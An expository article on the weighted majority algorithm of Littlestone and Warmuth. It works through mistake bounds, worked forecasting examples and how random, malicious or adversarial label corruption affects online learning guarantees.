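# The weighted majority algorithm and learning from corrupted labels

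## Learning from labels that may be wrong

The weighted majority algorithm makes yes-or-no predictions by taking a vote among many advisers whose quality is unknown in advance. After a wrong prediction, it cuts the voting weight of the advisers that erred. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced it in 1989. Their full technical report, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1992), proves that the number of wrong predictions never exceeds a constant times the sum of the best adviser's errors and the logarithm of the number of advisers. The proof makes no assumption about where the data come from, so the guarantee still holds when some of the answers that the method learns from are false. This makes the algorithm a natural candidate for learning from corrupted data.

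### Trials, predictors and labels

Blum's 1998 survey chapter, *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning*, introduces the problem with an example about predicting rain. Each morning, n forecasters predict whether it will rain that day. A learner sees their predictions, makes its own, and later finds out whether it rained. Each round is called a trial.

A predictor is any source of predictions that the learner combines with others, such as a person, a fixed rule or a learning program. Researchers usually call predictors "experts", although they need no expertise, and Blum assumes nothing about their quality or independence. The pool is the set of all n predictors. In the general form of the protocol, each trial begins with an instance, which is the information about the current case, such as the morning's air pressure and humidity. Every predictor receives the same instance and predicts 0 or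 1. The learner then makes its own prediction, receives a label, and passes the label to the whole pool so that any predictor capable of learning can learn from it.

The recorded label is the label the learner sees, and the true label is the one it would have seen without any error. If leaves block the rain gauge on a wet day, the recorded label is "dry" and the true label is "rain". A mistake is a prediction that disagrees with the recorded label, because the learner can check its predictions only against recorded labels. A forecast of rain on that day would therefore count as a mistake, even though it rained.

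A mistake bound is a limit on the number of mistakes that holds for every possible sequence of trials. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, points out that the bound holds even if an adversary chooses the instances and their order. This guarantee is stronger than "95 per cent accurate on average", which depends on future data resembling past data. However, the bound does not indicate when the mistakes will occur. One familiar instance could appear a thousand times in a row before the first instance that the learner has not yet learned to classify.

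No method can guarantee few mistakes without some assumption. If a coin toss decided each label, every learner would be wrong about half the time. The simplest assumption is that at least one predictor in the pool makes few mistakes.

### The halving algorithm

Suppose one forecaster is never wrong, every recorded label is true, and the learner does not know which forecaster is perfect. The learner can keep a list of the forecasters that have made no mistakes, predict whatever most of them predict, and at the end of each day remove those that were wrong. Littlestone called this the halving algorithm and traced the idea to several earlier papers. The oldest is *On the prediction of general recursive functions*, a four-page note in Russian by Barzdiņš and Freivald (1972).

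The mistake bound follows from counting the forecasters left on the list. When the algorithm makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining forecasters were wrong, and the algorithm removes all of them. After M mistakes, at most n/2^M of the original n forecasters remain. The perfect forecaster is never removed, so n/2^M ≥ 1, and therefore M ≤ log2 n. The algorithm makes at most three mistakes with a pool of eight, nine with a thousand, and nineteen with a million, and the limit rises by one each time the pool doubles.

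The algorithm often makes fewer mistakes than this bound allows. In an example adapted from Littlestone, each of 365 forecasters predicts rain on only one day of the year, a different day for each. If one of them is perfect, the halving algorithm makes at most one mistake all year, although log2 365 is about 8.5. But Littlestone and Warmuth construct classes of functions on which every deterministic method can be forced to make log2 n mistakes, rounded down to a whole number.

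Barzdiņš and Freivald considered a harder problem than a finite pool. One function in an infinite list of computable functions generates a sequence of numbers, and a strategy has to guess each number from those before it. Freivalds, Barzdiņš and Podnieks later retold the proof in *Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions*. The strategy gives the i-th function a fixed positive weight p_i, with all the weights adding up to 1. It drops every function that disagrees with the numbers seen so far, and guesses the number that has the most weight behind it. If the guess is wrong, the functions that gave the right number held at most half of the remaining weight, so each error removes at least half. If the i-th function is the true one, the remaining weight never falls below p_i. After k errors, 2^k · p_i ≤ 1, so k is at most log2(1/p_i). With weights that shrink only slightly faster than 1/i, this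 bound is about log2 i plus smaller terms. With equal weights on n functions, it is log2 n again.

So the method used weights from the start. A function kept its full weight until its first error, then lost all of it at once.

### What one false label does

Removing a forecaster after one recorded error is harmless only while every label is true. Suppose that one of eight forecasters, Anna, is always right. On Monday she and two others predict a dry day, the other five predict rain, and the day stays dry. But a garden sprinkler fills the gauge, so the record shows rain. The halving algorithm removes Anna and the two others who were right. It had predicted rain itself, so its mistake count gives no sign of the false label. The five remaining forecasters were all wrong on Monday. Each will be removed at the next recorded error, and if all five err again, the algorithm will have no forecasters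 left.

Littlestone notes that the log2 n bound also holds for a variant that changes the list only after the algorithm's own mistakes. This variant would have kept Anna on Monday, but it offers no real protection because removal is still permanent. Had Anna been in the majority, the algorithm would have predicted "dry", the false record would have made that prediction count as a mistake, and the algorithm would have removed Anna and everyone who agreed with her.

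The same fragility affects procedures that learn from a fixed batch of examples. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) describes a simple procedure that outputs any rule agreeing with all the examples, and notes that a single erroneous example can leave no such rule. Similarly, Littlestone and Warmuth note that if no function in the pool agrees with every label, the halving algorithm eventually eliminates the whole pool. To avoid this, they multiply the weight of a predictor that disagrees with a label by a penalty factor β, at least 0 and less than 1, instead of removing the predictor. Setting β to 0 gives the halving algorithm, but with any larger β, one disagreement cannot eliminate a predictor.

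### How data go bad

How much harm false labels do depends heavily on what produced them. Random label noise is the mildest case. Angluin and Laird define it as reversing each example's label independently with a fixed probability p below one half. At one half, the labels carry no information. Their example is a customs official who is learning to recognise smugglers but occasionally misses contraband or blames a traveller for contraband that someone else hid in the luggage.

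Noise of this sort averages out, and the arithmetic is short. Take a candidate rule that differs from the true rule on a fraction d of instances. It disagrees with the recorded labels when it is wrong and the label is true, or when it is right and the label is false, so its rate of disagreement is

d(1 − p) + (1 − d)p = p + d(1 − 2p).

The true rule disagrees with the recorded labels only where they are false, and every other rule disagrees more often. If 10 per cent of labels are false, the true rule disagrees with 10 per cent of them, while a rule that is wrong on 5 per cent of instances disagrees with 14 per cent. This difference becomes detectable with enough examples, and Angluin and Laird prove that picking the rule with the fewest disagreements is then good enough. They also show that finding that rule can be computationally intractable.

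An adversary who chooses which labels to flip can do more harm than random noise with far fewer flips. The same two rules differ on 5 per cent of instances. If the adversary flips the labels on slightly more than half of those instances, the wrong rule fits the labels better than the true one. That takes just over 2.5 per cent of all labels, a quarter of the random noise that did no lasting harm. More data does not help if the adversary keeps flipping at the same rate. Blum treats this case by assuming nothing about how labels relate to instances and asking only that the learner do nearly as well as the best rule in some chosen class.

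Sometimes errors corrupt both the instance and its label. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li study a model from Leslie Valiant in which each example has a fixed chance of coming from an adversary instead of the source of correct examples. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows both the true rule and the learning algorithm's current internal state. Kearns and Li have fairly ordinary causes in mind, such as an occasionally faulty teacher or unreliable transmission equipment. They assume the worst because hardware failures can corrupt data unpredictably.

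The lowest achievable error also depends on who picks the examples to corrupt. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare malicious noise, where chance decides which examples the adversary may replace, with nasty noise, where the adversary chooses them after seeing the entire data set. For a noise rate p, the lowest error that a deterministic rule can generally reach is p/(1 − p) under malicious noise and 2p under nasty noise. At a noise rate of 5 per cent, these are about 5.3 and 10 per cent.

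For algorithms that run in reasonable time, the comparison depends on whether the distribution of instances is fixed in advance. Blanc and colleagues prove that if the learner must handle any distribution, a class of functions efficiently learnable under malicious noise is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise at the same noise rate, with some loss of accuracy. If the distribution is fixed, the noise rates a learner can tolerate under the two models may differ by an arbitrarily large factor. This result relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Both noise models are closely related to data poisoning, the deliberate tampering with training data to make a learner err.

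Finally, labels can be unpredictable even when they are all correct. Two mornings may have the same pressure and humidity, yet it may rain on only one of the days. No function of pressure and humidity can fit both days, because the instance contains too little information to determine the label.

### Anomalies

Littlestone and Warmuth count disagreements rather than model each of these causes separately. A trial is an anomaly with respect to a given function if its recorded label differs from the function's output on that trial's instance. The number of anomalies for a pool of functions, written η, is the smallest count that any function in the pool achieves. This definition covers flipped labels, doctored instances, inserted examples and uninformative examples. It also covers clean data generated by a function that is not in the pool.

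If an adversary falsifies k labels and the pool contains a function that gives the true label on every trial, that function disagrees with the recorded labels on only those k trials, so η is at most k. η can be smaller, because another function may fit the recorded labels better.

The anomalous trials often can't be identified and deleted, because nothing determines which trials they are. Suppose that over one week a first rule disagrees with the record only on Wednesday, and a second rule only on Saturday. Then η is 1, but the anomaly is Wednesday under the first rule and Saturday under the second, and the week's record gives no reason to prefer either rule. Littlestone and Warmuth mention this possibility when they define the term, and their bounds depend only on η, not on which trials are anomalous.

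An anomaly can be a true label, and a false label may not count as an anomaly. The false "rain" label that the sprinkler caused on Monday is an anomaly with respect to Anna's forecasts but not with respect to those of the five who had said "rain". If one of those five matched every later label, η would be 0 even though Monday's label was false.

The definition works for fixed functions, whose answers do not depend on earlier labels. With a learning program, one false label may cause several mistakes because it can also affect the program's predictions on later trials. For pools that contain such programs, Littlestone and Warmuth state their results in terms of m, the number of mistakes the best predictor makes.

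### Where the algorithm came from

Littlestone and Warmuth cite the halving algorithm, Littlestone's own work on mistake bounds, and a 1988 paper by Alfredo DeSantis, George Markowsky and Mark Wegman, which applied a similar weighting method to an infinite list of probability distributions. Blum credits these two groups and Volodimir Vovk, whose paper on "aggregating strategies" appeared in 1990, with the first studies of the problem in computational learning theory. Researchers in other fields had already been studying closely related problems under names such as "universal prediction" and the "sequential compound decision problem".

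The weighted majority algorithm first appeared in 1989, in a six-page paper in the proceedings of the IEEE Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science and in a Santa Cruz technical report. Littlestone and Warmuth issued a new report, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, in October 1991 and revised it in October 1992. The new report derives the bounds more generally, includes several proofs missing from the 1989 versions, and discusses a randomized form of the vote at greater length. The journal *Information and Computation* published the full paper in February 1994.

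## Running the algorithm and proving its mistake bound

The halving algorithm removes a predictor after a single mistake, which is too harsh when some labels may be false. A plain majority vote ignores past mistakes. Charikar (2013) points out in *Learning from Experts* that such a vote can be wrong on every trial even if one predictor in the pool is never wrong. The weighted majority algorithm reduces the weight of predictors that make mistakes but keeps them in the pool.

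### The steps

The learner first chooses a penalty factor β, which is at least 0 and less than 1. It then proceeds as follows.

1. Give every predictor a weight of 1.
2. When an instance arrives, collect the predictions. Add up the weights of the predictors that predict 0 and call the total q0. Add up the weights of those that predict 1 and call the total q1.
3. Predict 0 if q0 is larger and 1 if q1 is larger. If they are equal, predict either.
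4. When the recorded label arrives, multiply the weight of every predictor that disagreed with it by β. Leave the other weights alone.
5. Return to step 2 for the next trial.

If β is 1/2, a predictor with k recorded errors has a weight of 1/2^k. Excluding the computation needed to run the predictors, the work on each trial grows in proportion to the number of predictors.

Sedgewick and Wayne (2025), in *Multiplicative Weights*, implement the algorithm in a Java class of fewer than thirty lines. Their program stores each predictor's weight as a double-precision number and halves it each time that predictor errs. After 1,075 halvings the weight rounds to exactly zero, which permanently eliminates the predictor. Storing error counts instead of weights avoids this problem. Only the ratios between weights affect the vote, so a program can subtract the smallest count from every count before converting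 the counts into weights.

Littlestone and Warmuth apply step 4 only after the learner's own mistakes, while Blum's survey applies it on every trial. The same mistake bound holds for any version that updates after every mistake, whether or not it also updates on other trials. Blum (2025), in *Online learning*, calls a learner conservative if it changes only after a mistake. He shows that when some function fits every label, a deterministic learner can be made conservative without weakening its mistake bound. The learner returns to its previous state after each trial it got right. The trials it got wrong still form a sequence that the function fits, so the original bound covers them.

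### Six days with one false record

Suppose the pool consists of four forecasters, always listed in the order Anna, Ben, Carla, David, and Anna is always right about the weather. On Wednesday it rains, but leaves block the gauge and the record shows a dry day. The other five records are correct. In the table, 1 means rain and 0 means dry, β is 1/2, and the weights change on every trial.

| Day | Forecasts | Recorded label | q1 and q0 | Weighted vote | Weights after the trial | Halving algorithm's vote | Halving algorithm's list after the trial |
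|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 3 and 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1/2 | 1 | Anna, Ben, Carla |
| Tuesday | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 3 | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1/4 | 0 | Anna, Ben, Carla |
| Wednesday | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 (false) | 2.25 and 1 | 1 (mistake) | 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1/8 | 1 (mistake) | Carla |
| Thursday | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1.125 and 1 | 1 (mistake) | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/16 | 1 (mistake) | nobody |
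| Friday | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1.0625 and 0.5 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/16 | none | nobody |
| Saturday | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.8125 | 0 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 1/16 | none | nobody |

On Wednesday the weighted vote correctly favours rain, but the false record makes that prediction count as a mistake, so the learner halves the weights of Anna, Ben and David. Carla was wrong about the weather, yet she now has twice Anna's weight. On Thursday she and David narrowly outvote Anna and Ben, and the learner wrongly predicts rain. It then halves Carla's weight, making it equal to Anna's. The learner is right on Friday and Saturday, and by the end of the week Anna has twice the weight of anyone else.

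The learner made two mistakes according to the record but was wrong about the weather only once, on Thursday. If Wednesday's record had been correct, it would have made no mistakes all week.

The halving algorithm makes the same two mistakes, but the false record removes Anna and Ben from its list and Thursday's true record removes Carla, so by Friday it has no basis for a prediction.

### The proof

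The proof tracks the total weight of the pool. Every mistake by the learner removes at least a fixed fraction of this total. But the total cannot fall below the weight of the best predictor, which stays high if that predictor makes few mistakes. The learner therefore cannot make many mistakes unless the best predictor also makes many.

Suppose the learner predicts 0 and the recorded label is 1. The learner chose 0, so q0 is at least as large as q1. Step 4 multiplies the weights behind 0 by β and leaves the weights behind 1 alone, which makes the new total βq0 + q1. Adding a quantity that is not negative gives an upper limit:

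βq0 + q1 ≤ βq0 + q1 + ((1 − β)/2)(q0 − q1) = ((1 + β)/2)(q0 + q1).

If the learner wrongly predicts 1, the same argument works with q0 and q1 exchanged. Each mistake therefore leaves at most (1 + β)/2 of the total weight. For β = 1/2 this fraction is three quarters, because at least half of the weight was on the wrong prediction and the update removes half of that. On trials without a mistake, the total stays the same or falls.

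Let w_init be the total weight at the start, w_fin the total at the end, and M the number of mistakes the learner makes. Then

w_fin ≤ w_init · ((1 + β)/2)^M.

Taking logarithms and solving for M gives Theorem 2.1 of Littlestone and Warmuth:

M ≤ log(w_init/w_fin) / log(2/(1 + β)).

The logarithms may have any base, provided it is the same above and below the line.

The next step brings in the best predictor. It starts with weight 1 and errs m times, so its final weight is at least β^m. If the learner updates only after its own mistakes, some of the predictor's errors go unpunished, and its weight can only be higher. The final total is therefore at least β^m, while the initial total is n. Substituting these two values gives Corollary 2.1, which holds for any β above 0:

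M ≤ (log n + m log(1/β)) / log(2/(1 + β)).

For β = 1/2 and logarithms to base 2, log2(1/β) is 1 and log2(4/3) is about 0.415. The bound becomes

M ≤ 2.41(m + log2 n).

In the six-day example, the total weight fell from 3.25 to 2.125 on Wednesday and to 1.5625 on Thursday. Each time, less than three quarters of the previous total remained, as the proof requires. Anna had one recorded error in a pool of four, so Corollary 2.1 gives a bound of 2.41 × 3 ≈ 7.2, or seven mistakes, which is no restriction over six days. Theorem 2.1 gives a bound of four because it uses the actual final total of 1.0625, which includes the weight the other three forecasters still have.

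The bound is often uninformative over short runs. *Online Learning with Experts* (Sauerwald, 2022) works through an example with ten trials and three predictors, in which the algorithm makes five mistakes and the best predictor makes three. The corollary allows up to eleven mistakes, more than the number of trials. The bound becomes informative over longer runs. If the best of four predictors makes ten mistakes in a thousand trials, the algorithm makes at most 28.

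As the number of trials grows, the logarithm matters less, but the multiplier on m still matters. Sedgewick and Wayne calculate that if the best predictor is wrong on 10 per cent of trials, the guaranteed error rate approaches 24.1 per cent. At 20 per cent, the guarantee is about 48 per cent, hardly better than tossing a coin. Above roughly 41.5 per cent, the bound exceeds the number of trials and is useless.

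Textbooks often write β as 1 − ε. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses the same proof to obtain, for ε between 0 and 1/2,

M ≤ 2(1 + ε)m + (2 ln n)/ε.

With this notation, each mistake leaves at most 1 − ε/2 of the total, so (1 − ε)^m ≤ n(1 − ε/2)^M. The textbook takes natural logarithms and applies the inequalities −x − x² ≤ ln(1 − x) ≤ −x, which gives

−m(ε + ε²) ≤ ln n − Mε/2.

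Solving for M yields the bound. The approximations make it slightly weaker than Corollary 2.1. At ε = 1/2, the bound is 3m + 2.77 log2 n, compared with 2.41m + 2.41 log2 n in the corollary. However, the formula makes it easy to see that a milder penalty brings the multiplier on m closer to 2 and increases the logarithmic term. *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) still cites the bound in this form, without the exact constant on the logarithm, as the standard result for the deterministic algorithm.

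### Why the damage from a false label is limited

A false label changes the weights by a fixed factor, and later labels can outweigh that change. When β is 1/2 and the weights change on every trial, the ratio of Anna's weight to Carla's is 2 raised to the power of Carla's recorded errors minus Anna's. Wednesday's false label gave Anna an error she had not made and spared Carla one that she had, so the ratio became a quarter of what it should have been. Anna's weight was half of Carla's when it should have been twice as large as Carla's.

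That factor of four never disappears, but each later trial on which Carla errs and Anna doesn't doubles the ratio of Anna's weight to Carla's. Of the two, only Carla erred on Thursday and Friday, so Anna regained her two-to-one lead. When two forecasters agree, a false label changes both weights by the same factor or changes neither, so their ratio stays the same. For any β above 0, one false label can shift the ratio between two fixed predictors by a factor of at most 1/β². The timing of the false label doesn't affect the final weights, because they depend on how many recorded errors each predictor has, not on the order of those errors.

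Littlestone and Warmuth explain that β must be below 1 so that the algorithm can concentrate on good predictors, and above 0 so that later updates can reverse a step in the wrong direction.

This protection raises the mistake bound when the labels are clean. With a thousand predictors, one of them perfect, the halving algorithm makes at most nine mistakes, while the bound for weighted majority with β = 1/2 is 24.

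A simpler remedy is to keep the halving algorithm and restore the whole pool whenever the list becomes empty. In the example, this would have produced correct predictions on Friday and Saturday. But it would also have given David's vote the same weight as Anna's, even though his predictions had disagreed with the record on all four previous days. Blum considers the method wasteful because the learner repeatedly discards what it has learned.

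Sedgewick and Wayne prove that the restarting version makes at most (m + 1)(1 + log2 n) mistakes. The learner may have to search the whole pool again after each restart, so m multiplies the logarithm instead of being added to it. With a thousand predictors, if the best one makes ten mistakes, the bound is 120 mistakes for the restarting version and 48 for the weighted majority algorithm.

### Initial weights as prior trust

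The learner may have reason to trust some predictors more than others before the first trial. It can then give them larger initial weights. The proof needs only one change. If predictor i starts with weight w_i and makes m_i mistakes, its final weight is at least w_i · β^(m_i), and the bound becomes

M ≤ (log(w_init/w_i) + m_i log(1/β)) / log(2/(1 + β)).

With equal initial weights, w_init/w_i equals n and the formula reduces to Corollary 2.1. The inequality holds for every predictor, so the lowest value across predictors bounds the learner's mistakes.

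Suppose the learner gives Anna an initial weight of 5 and the other three forecasters 1 each. The weights total 8, so Anna's logarithmic term falls from log2 4 = 2 to log2(8/5) ≈ 0.68. If she has one recorded error and β is 1/2, the bound drops from seven mistakes to four. If Ben has the single recorded error instead, his term is log2 8 = 3 and the bound rises from seven to nine.

For β = 1/2, halving a predictor's initial weight has the same effect as counting one error against it before the first round. A predictor that starts with a quarter of another's weight must make two fewer errors to reach the same weight. Poorly chosen initial weights therefore add fairly few mistakes to the bound. Even if the best predictor gets only 1 per cent of the initial weight, the logarithmic term adds just 16 mistakes. But a predictor that starts with zero weight never gains any influence, however many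 correct predictions it makes.

Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, use the same idea in a broader setting, where a learner divides its stake among several strategies. They describe the initial weights as a "prior" and recommend giving the most weight to the strategies expected to do best.

The weights have an exact Bayesian interpretation in one special case. Suppose one function in the pool determines the true labels, and each recorded label is independently wrong with probability p, where 0 < p < 1/2. If a given function is the right one and disagrees with k of t recorded labels, the probability of those labels is p^k · (1 − p)^(t−k). For a fixed t, this is proportional to (p/(1 − p))^k. A learner that sets β to p/(1 − p), updates on every trial and starts with its prior probabilities as weights therefore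 keeps each weight proportional to the probability that the function is the right one, given the labels so far. Halving the weights corresponds to p = 1/3, or an average of one false label in three. The mistake bound holds without any of these assumptions.

When the pool consists of functions, a learner that knows little about them can favour those with short descriptions. Blum assigns a weight of 1/2^s to a function whose description takes s bits, using a code in which no description is the beginning of another. The total weight is then at most 1, because 1/2^s is the chance that a string of random bits begins with a given description, and the string can begin with only one of them. If some function fits every label, the halving algorithm with these weights makes at most one mistake per bit of that function's description. The weighted majority algorithm with β = 1/2 also allows for false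 labels, and its bound is 2.41(m + s).

Littlestone and Warmuth work out how far a learner can favour some functions over others when one of them fits every label. The learner assigns each function i a whole number M_i, the most mistakes it is allowed to make if that function is the one that fits every label. If the sum of 1/2^(M_i) over all functions is less than 2, the learner can stay within all these limits by giving each function i an initial weight of 1/2^(M_i) and setting β to 0.

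With four functions, for example, the limits can be 0, 2, 2 and 2. The favourite, with limit 0, starts with weight 1 and the others with 1/4 each, so it outvotes the other three together until its first error. The limits 0, 1, 2 and 3 are also possible, but 0, 1, 2 and 2 are not covered, because the starting weights would sum to exactly 2. No deterministic method can do better on a pool in which every possible pattern of yes and no answers occurs on some instance. With n functions, that requires at least 2^n different instances, so the result applies only to pools that are small compared with the number of possible instances.

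### What the proof assumes

The proof uses only arithmetic on the weights, so it holds however the instances and labels arise. The bound holds even if an adversary knows all the current weights and chooses each label after seeing the learner's prediction, although the adversary can increase m by choosing labels that the best predictor gets wrong.

The bound also holds when most of the predictors are wrong on the same trials. Suppose 99 of 100 predictors are copies of one program that is always wrong, and the last is always right. With β = 1/2, the copies outvote the good predictor on the first seven trials, so the algorithm makes seven mistakes. By the eighth trial, the copies' combined weight has fallen to 99/128, less than the good predictor's weight of 1, and the algorithm predicts correctly from then on. The bound for this pool is 16 mistakes.

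The bound is useful only if some predictor in the pool disagrees with few of the recorded labels. A predictor like Anna, who is always right about the true labels, therefore helps only if most of the recorded labels are true.

The learner must also receive a label after each trial. In some applications, whether it receives one depends on its decision. For example, a bank that refuses a loan does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The learner can skip unlabelled trials and update its weights on the rest, but the bound then limits only its mistakes on the labelled trials.

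## Working out what each corrupted label costs

Each falsified label raises η, the number of anomalies for the best function in the pool, by at most one. Putting η in place of the best predictor's mistakes in Corollary 2.1 gives

M ≤ (log n + η log(1/β)) / log(2/(1 + β)).

The mistake bound rises by one amount for each anomaly and by another each time the pool doubles in size. Both amounts depend on the penalty factor β.

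### Choosing β for the corruption expected

The last three columns of the table apply the bound to a pool of 1,024 functions.

| β | Mistakes per anomaly | Mistakes per doubling of the pool | Bound with η = 0 | Bound with η = 20 | Bound with η = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 11 | 88 | 3,863 |
| 0.5 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 24 | 72 | 2,433 |
| 0.9 | 2.05 | 13.5 | 135 | 176 | 2,189 |

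With β at 0.1, bad predictors lose their influence after a few errors, so a large pool adds few mistakes. But a single false label cuts a good predictor's weight by 90%. With β at 0.9, a false label cuts it by only 10%, but the learner takes much longer to separate good predictors from bad ones.

For this pool, β = 0.1 gives the lowest of the three bounds for up to 8 anomalies, β = 0.5 for 9 to 312, and β = 0.9 for 313 or more. Searching over all values of β lowers the bound only slightly. The best value is about 0.39 for 20 anomalies, with a bound of 70, and about 0.85 for 1,000 anomalies, with a bound of 2,173.

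A simple approximation works when η is much larger than ln n. Write β as 1 − ε. For small ε, the cost per anomaly is about 2 + ε/2 and the pool contributes about (2 ln n)/ε, so the bound is roughly

2η + εη/2 + (2 ln n)/ε.

This expression is smallest when ε = 2√(ln n/η), where it equals 2η + 2√(η ln n). For 1,024 functions and 1,000 anomalies, that is about 2,167.

The learner must choose β before it knows η. If it sets β to 0.85 and only 20 anomalies occur, the bound is 130 instead of 70. If it sets β to 0.39 and 1,000 occur, the bound is about 2,600 instead of 2,173. Other methods have the same problem. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, notes that learning algorithms often need an upper limit on the corruption level, and that a learner can estimate one from the data if the noise is random. The learner can also start with a low guess for η and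 double it whenever the data show that it is too low. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, use doubling to avoid assuming that the learner knows the limit.

### Two mistakes per anomaly is the least a deterministic learner can guarantee

Littlestone and Warmuth write opt(F, η) for the best mistake bound that any deterministic learner can guarantee on sequences with at most η anomalies for a class F of functions. Their Theorem 8.1 states that if F contains at least two functions, then

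opt(F, η) ≥ opt(F, 0) + 2η.

The proof describes an adversary who picks the instances and labels in two stages. During the first stage, at least one function in F fits every label. Littlestone had shown earlier that the adversary can arrange instances in a binary tree with opt(F, 0) levels. At each instance in the tree, some of the functions that fit the labels so far output 0 and others output 1. The adversary starts at the top of the tree, gives each instance the opposite of the label the learner predicts, and moves down the branch for the label given, until one level remains. The learner has then made opt(F, 0) − 1 mistakes, and two functions that still fit all the labels, f1 and f2, disagree on some instance x.

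In the second stage, the adversary presents x for 2η + 1 consecutive rounds and again records the opposite of each prediction, so the learner is wrong every time. Among 2η + 1 labels, either 0 or 1 appears at most η times. Whichever of f1 and f2 outputs the more frequent label therefore has at most η anomalies, and the sequence stays within the limit. The learner makes (opt(F, 0) − 1) + (2η + 1) = opt(F, 0) + 2η mistakes in total.

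The adversary cannot safely add another repetition, because the labels on 2η + 2 copies of x might split evenly, giving both functions η + 1 anomalies. The learner also gains nothing by giving the same answer every time. If it always predicts 0 for x, every label is 1 and the second stage contains no anomalies, but the learner still makes 2η + 1 mistakes.

Suppose a learner has four rules for forecasting rain: "never", "always", "when the pressure is low" and "when the air is humid". On clean data, the best possible bound for these rules is two mistakes. Now suppose an adversary may use three anomalies. It first presents a morning with low pressure and dry air. The learner predicts a dry day, so the adversary records rain, which only "always" and "when the pressure is low" predicted. The adversary then presents seven humid mornings with high pressure, on which these two rules disagree, and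 contradicts the learner each time. If the learner predicts "dry" four times and "rain" three times, the record shows four rainy days and three dry ones. "Always" is wrong only on the three dry days, so the adversary has stayed within its limit of three anomalies. Counting the first morning, the learner has made eight mistakes, which equals 2 + 2 × 3.

The adversary relies on knowing each prediction before it chooses the label, which a learner that randomises its predictions can prevent.

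For pools of 1,024 functions on which the best mistake bound without anomalies is 10, Theorem 8.1 gives a lower bound of 50 mistakes with 20 anomalies, while weighted majority with the best β guarantees at most 70. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Freund, Helmbold and Warmuth showed in 1996 that a weighting scheme that uses sums of binomial coefficients instead of powers of β has a better worst-case bound.

Their scheme extends the halving algorithm to a learner that knows η in advance. For each function, imagine one copy for every way of choosing up to η of the learner's first q mistakes. On the chosen trials, the copy reverses the function's output. If the best function has at most η anomalies, one of its copies is right on all q trials. The learner predicts with the majority of the copies and, after each of its mistakes, removes the copies that were wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of them,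 so

2^q ≤ n · [C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + … + C(q, η)],

where C(q, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of q. A function's weight is the number of its copies that remain. The largest q that satisfies the inequality is the mistake bound. For 1,024 functions it is 65 with 20 anomalies and about 2,140 with 1,000.

Filmus and colleagues prove that the best deterministic bound for any class is 2η, plus a term proportional to opt(F, 0), plus at most a constant times √(η · opt(F, 0)). This settles a question that Peter Auer and Philip Long studied in 1999, and it covers infinite classes, for which a bound containing log n is useless. Two mistakes per anomaly is therefore the best guarantee a deterministic learner can achieve, apart from terms that matter less as η grows.

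### Mistakes about the weather and mistakes about the record

All of these bounds are on recorded mistakes, which are predictions that differ from the recorded label. A person deciding whether to take an umbrella cares about true mistakes, where the prediction differs from the true label. Whenever the learner makes a true mistake, either it also makes a recorded mistake or the recorded label is false. The number of true mistakes is therefore at most the number of recorded mistakes plus the number of false labels.

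Suppose the function that gives the true labels is in the pool and no other function fits the record better. Then exactly η labels are false, and the learner makes at most M + η mistakes against the true labels. With β = 1/2, this limit is 3.41η + 2.41 log2 n.

If the learner changes its weights only after recorded mistakes, a closer count gives a much lower limit. Let a be the number of false labels on which the learner predicts the truth, so that the record wrongly counts a mistake. Let b be the number on which it predicts the false label, so that the record misses a true mistake. The number of true mistakes is M − a + b. The learner penalises the true function only on the a trials, because on the b trials it sees no mistake and leaves the weights alone. The true function's final weight is therefore β^a, and a replaces η in the mistake bound. With β = 1/2,

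true mistakes ≤ 2.41(a + log2 n) − a + b = 1.41a + b + 2.41 log2 n.

Since a + b = η, this is at most 1.41η + 2.41 log2 n.

The version that updates on every trial also penalises the true function when the learner agrees with a false label, which can do harm. Suppose the pool contains only Anna, who is always right, and Ben, who is always wrong, and the learner follows Ben whenever their weights are equal. The first ten labels are false and all later ones are true. Under either version, the learner follows Ben for the first ten trials and makes ten true mistakes, none of which appear in the record.

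If the learner updates the weights on every trial with β = 1/2, Anna's weight has by then fallen to 1/1,024. The learner follows Ben for another eleven days before Anna's weight exceeds his, and makes 21 true mistakes in total. If the learner updates only after mistakes, the weights are still equal on the eleventh day. It errs once more, halves Ben's weight and follows Anna from then on, for a total of 11 true mistakes.

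The adversary of Theorem 8.1 can force at least opt(F, 0) + η true mistakes, because all of its first-stage labels and at least η + 1 of its second-stage labels agree with the function it finally treats as true. Each false label therefore adds at least one true mistake in the worst case. A learner that updates only after mistakes comes close to this minimum when β is near 1. At β = 0.9, each false label adds 1.05 true mistakes.

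### The corruption level at which a guarantee becomes empty

A learner that guesses by tossing a coin is wrong about half the time. Over a long run the logarithmic term becomes negligible, so a guarantee of c mistakes per false label is no better than guessing once the share of false labels reaches 1/(2c). The table gives this threshold, assuming the pool contains the true function.

| β | Recorded mistakes | True mistakes, updating on every trial | True mistakes, updating only after mistakes |
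|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.0% | 10.3% | 17.5% |
| 0.5 | 20.8% | 14.7% | 35.5% |
| 0.9 | 24.3% | 16.4% | 47.4% |

In shorter runs, the guarantee tolerates a smaller share of false labels, especially when the penalty is mild. With 1,024 functions and 1,000 trials, the bound on recorded mistakes stays below 500 for up to 197 false labels at β = 0.5, but only up to 177 at the milder β = 0.9.

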